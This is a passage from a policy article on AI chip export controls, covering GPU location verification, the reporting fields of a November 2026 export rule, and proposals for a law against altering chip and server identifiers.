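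NVIDIA's own conduct has since weakened the objection more than Foster's recollection does. Eastland reports that the company announced it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report GPU locations for US government audits. NVIDIA could hardly require customers to use the software if it were infeasible.

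The criticism that the technology is "untested" is still fair, because Fleet Intelligence doesn't check signatures from Hopper GPUs and nobody has published error rates for location checks when owners are trying to cheat. But the bill also allows audits, which don't depend on new technology. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found that location checks would be the cheapest option, so companies may prefer them.

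The Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. False identifiers would then be much more valuable, because a smuggled chip that copied an authorised chip's identity could keep working.

### Does the November 2026 export rule require serial numbers?

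The export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 introduced a new monthly report for some AI chips. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries doesn't apply if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In return, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the exporter has to file reports. (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar licence requirement with a different exception.)

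The National Law Review lists what the reports must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and end users, the export classification, the product name and stock code, the computing performance, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers. A stock code, or SKU, identifies a product, so 1,000 identical servers would share one. If half of them later turned up in Shanghai, the report would show that the exporter had shipped servers of that kind, but not that these were the same ones.

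The rule also makes a chip's model more important. It now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits each operation works on. For an H200, that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 GPUs. For a B300, it is about 14,000 × 4, or 56,000, so the limit is about 214. A data centre that gave a Chinese customer 500 B300s would be far over the limit, but would seem to be well under it if the GPUs' identifiers showed them as H200s.

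An earlier BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), does require hardware checks for licensed exports of H200-class chips to China. An independent American laboratory must confirm the performance of every shipment, although the laboratory can test a sample that it chooses itself. This is a good test of whether the chips are the declared model. But the laboratory doesn't have to record serial numbers, so its certificate can't show that the chips in the crate came from the batch it tested. Listing the serial numbers on the certificate would fix this cheaply.

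Several known diversion routes pass through Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, which have their own export controls. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of American origin. Singapore requires permits for strategic goods, and in February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end users. Taiwan requires export permits for strategic high-tech goods, and Gigabyte's rack reportedly left with the necessary permits. These rules concern where goods are going and who will use them. None of the three seems to have a specific offence of altering a chip's number or a general requirement to list GPU serial numbers in permits.

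The United States has some leverage to change that. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, BIS warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. BIS could instead offer easier licensing to countries that collect serial numbers at import, and their customs authorities might accept that more readily.

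### What a rule on chip identifiers could contain

No published bill appears to make it an offence to alter a chip's identifier. The recommendations below for such a law are therefore inferences from the laws on guns, vehicles, phones and branded goods, and have no official backing.

A legislator would first have to decide which identifiers to protect. The British phone law covers any electronic identifier unique to a device, which leaves few gaps. For GPUs, that definition would also cover the UUIDs of virtual partitions, which operators create and delete in normal use. A rule limited to the number built into the chip would be too narrow, because the alleged smugglers changed only labels on boards and servers.

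A rule should probably list the identifiers that people may not alter. The list could include the die identifier, the device key, and the manufacturer's serial numbers for modules and servers, whether printed or stored in memory. The rule should also forbid making a device report another device's number. Customers could still add and remove their own asset tags.

A ban on altering identifiers needs an exception for repairs, which could follow either the British phone rule or the American vehicle rule. The British rule requires the manufacturer's written consent, which would give dishonest repair shops fewer excuses. But a data centre with 10,000 GPUs might need consent for about ten replacements a week, and an independent repairer would depend on a competitor's permission. The American exception for reasonable repairs is the better starting point for chips if the repairer also has to record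 the old and new numbers within, say, 30 days. Failing to keep the record could carry a fine, with prison reserved for people who meant to deceive.

Punishing possession of chips with altered identifiers would spare prosecutors from proving who altered them. But a bank that takes servers as collateral, or a landlord who rents out space in a data centre, may possess thousands of GPUs without having looked at their labels. An American possession law would also do little about chips already in China.

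The rule for car dealers fits better, because it punishes only people who knowingly hold altered goods for sale. Export regulations already forbid buying, storing or selling an item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally or is about to, so an offence of dealing in altered chips would mostly help when prosecutors can prove the alteration but not the illegal export. The government could take the chips themselves through forfeiture, with protection for innocent buyers.

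A missing identifier is suspicious, but a law that presumed guilt from it would be hard to defend. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a criminal presumption is invalid unless the presumed fact more likely than not follows from the proven one. In a mostly honest data centre, a single alarm is more likely to be wrong than right. A pallet of GPUs without identifiers in a warehouse is much more suspicious, but a jury can consider those circumstances without a presumption.

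A weaker presumption would be reasonable at the border. Customs officers could hold an AI server with no readable serial number until the exporter shows what it is. An honest exporter could often do this with a signature from the GPU and the manufacturer's record, perhaps within a day. This would be harder for an exporter shipping 32 unlabelled baseboards with paperwork that describes them as "adapters". The rule would burden exporters of older or refurbished hardware, so officers would need a time limit for releasing or seizing what they hold.

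Somebody also has to issue replacement numbers. The manufacturer is the obvious choice because it knows which numbers it has used and can link a new one to the device's certificate. But it might refuse to serve independent repairers, or go out of business while its GPUs are still in use. In those cases, a chip registry could issue the numbers, as the US government already does for some unmarked weapons and states do for vehicles.

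A replacement number should look different from an original, just as the letter R marks replacement car parts. Server technicians now often write the old number to a new mainboard, which keeps warranties simple but makes an honest repair look the same as a copied identity. Adding a suffix to the old number would preserve the link to the warranty, and inspectors who saw it would know to ask for the repair record.
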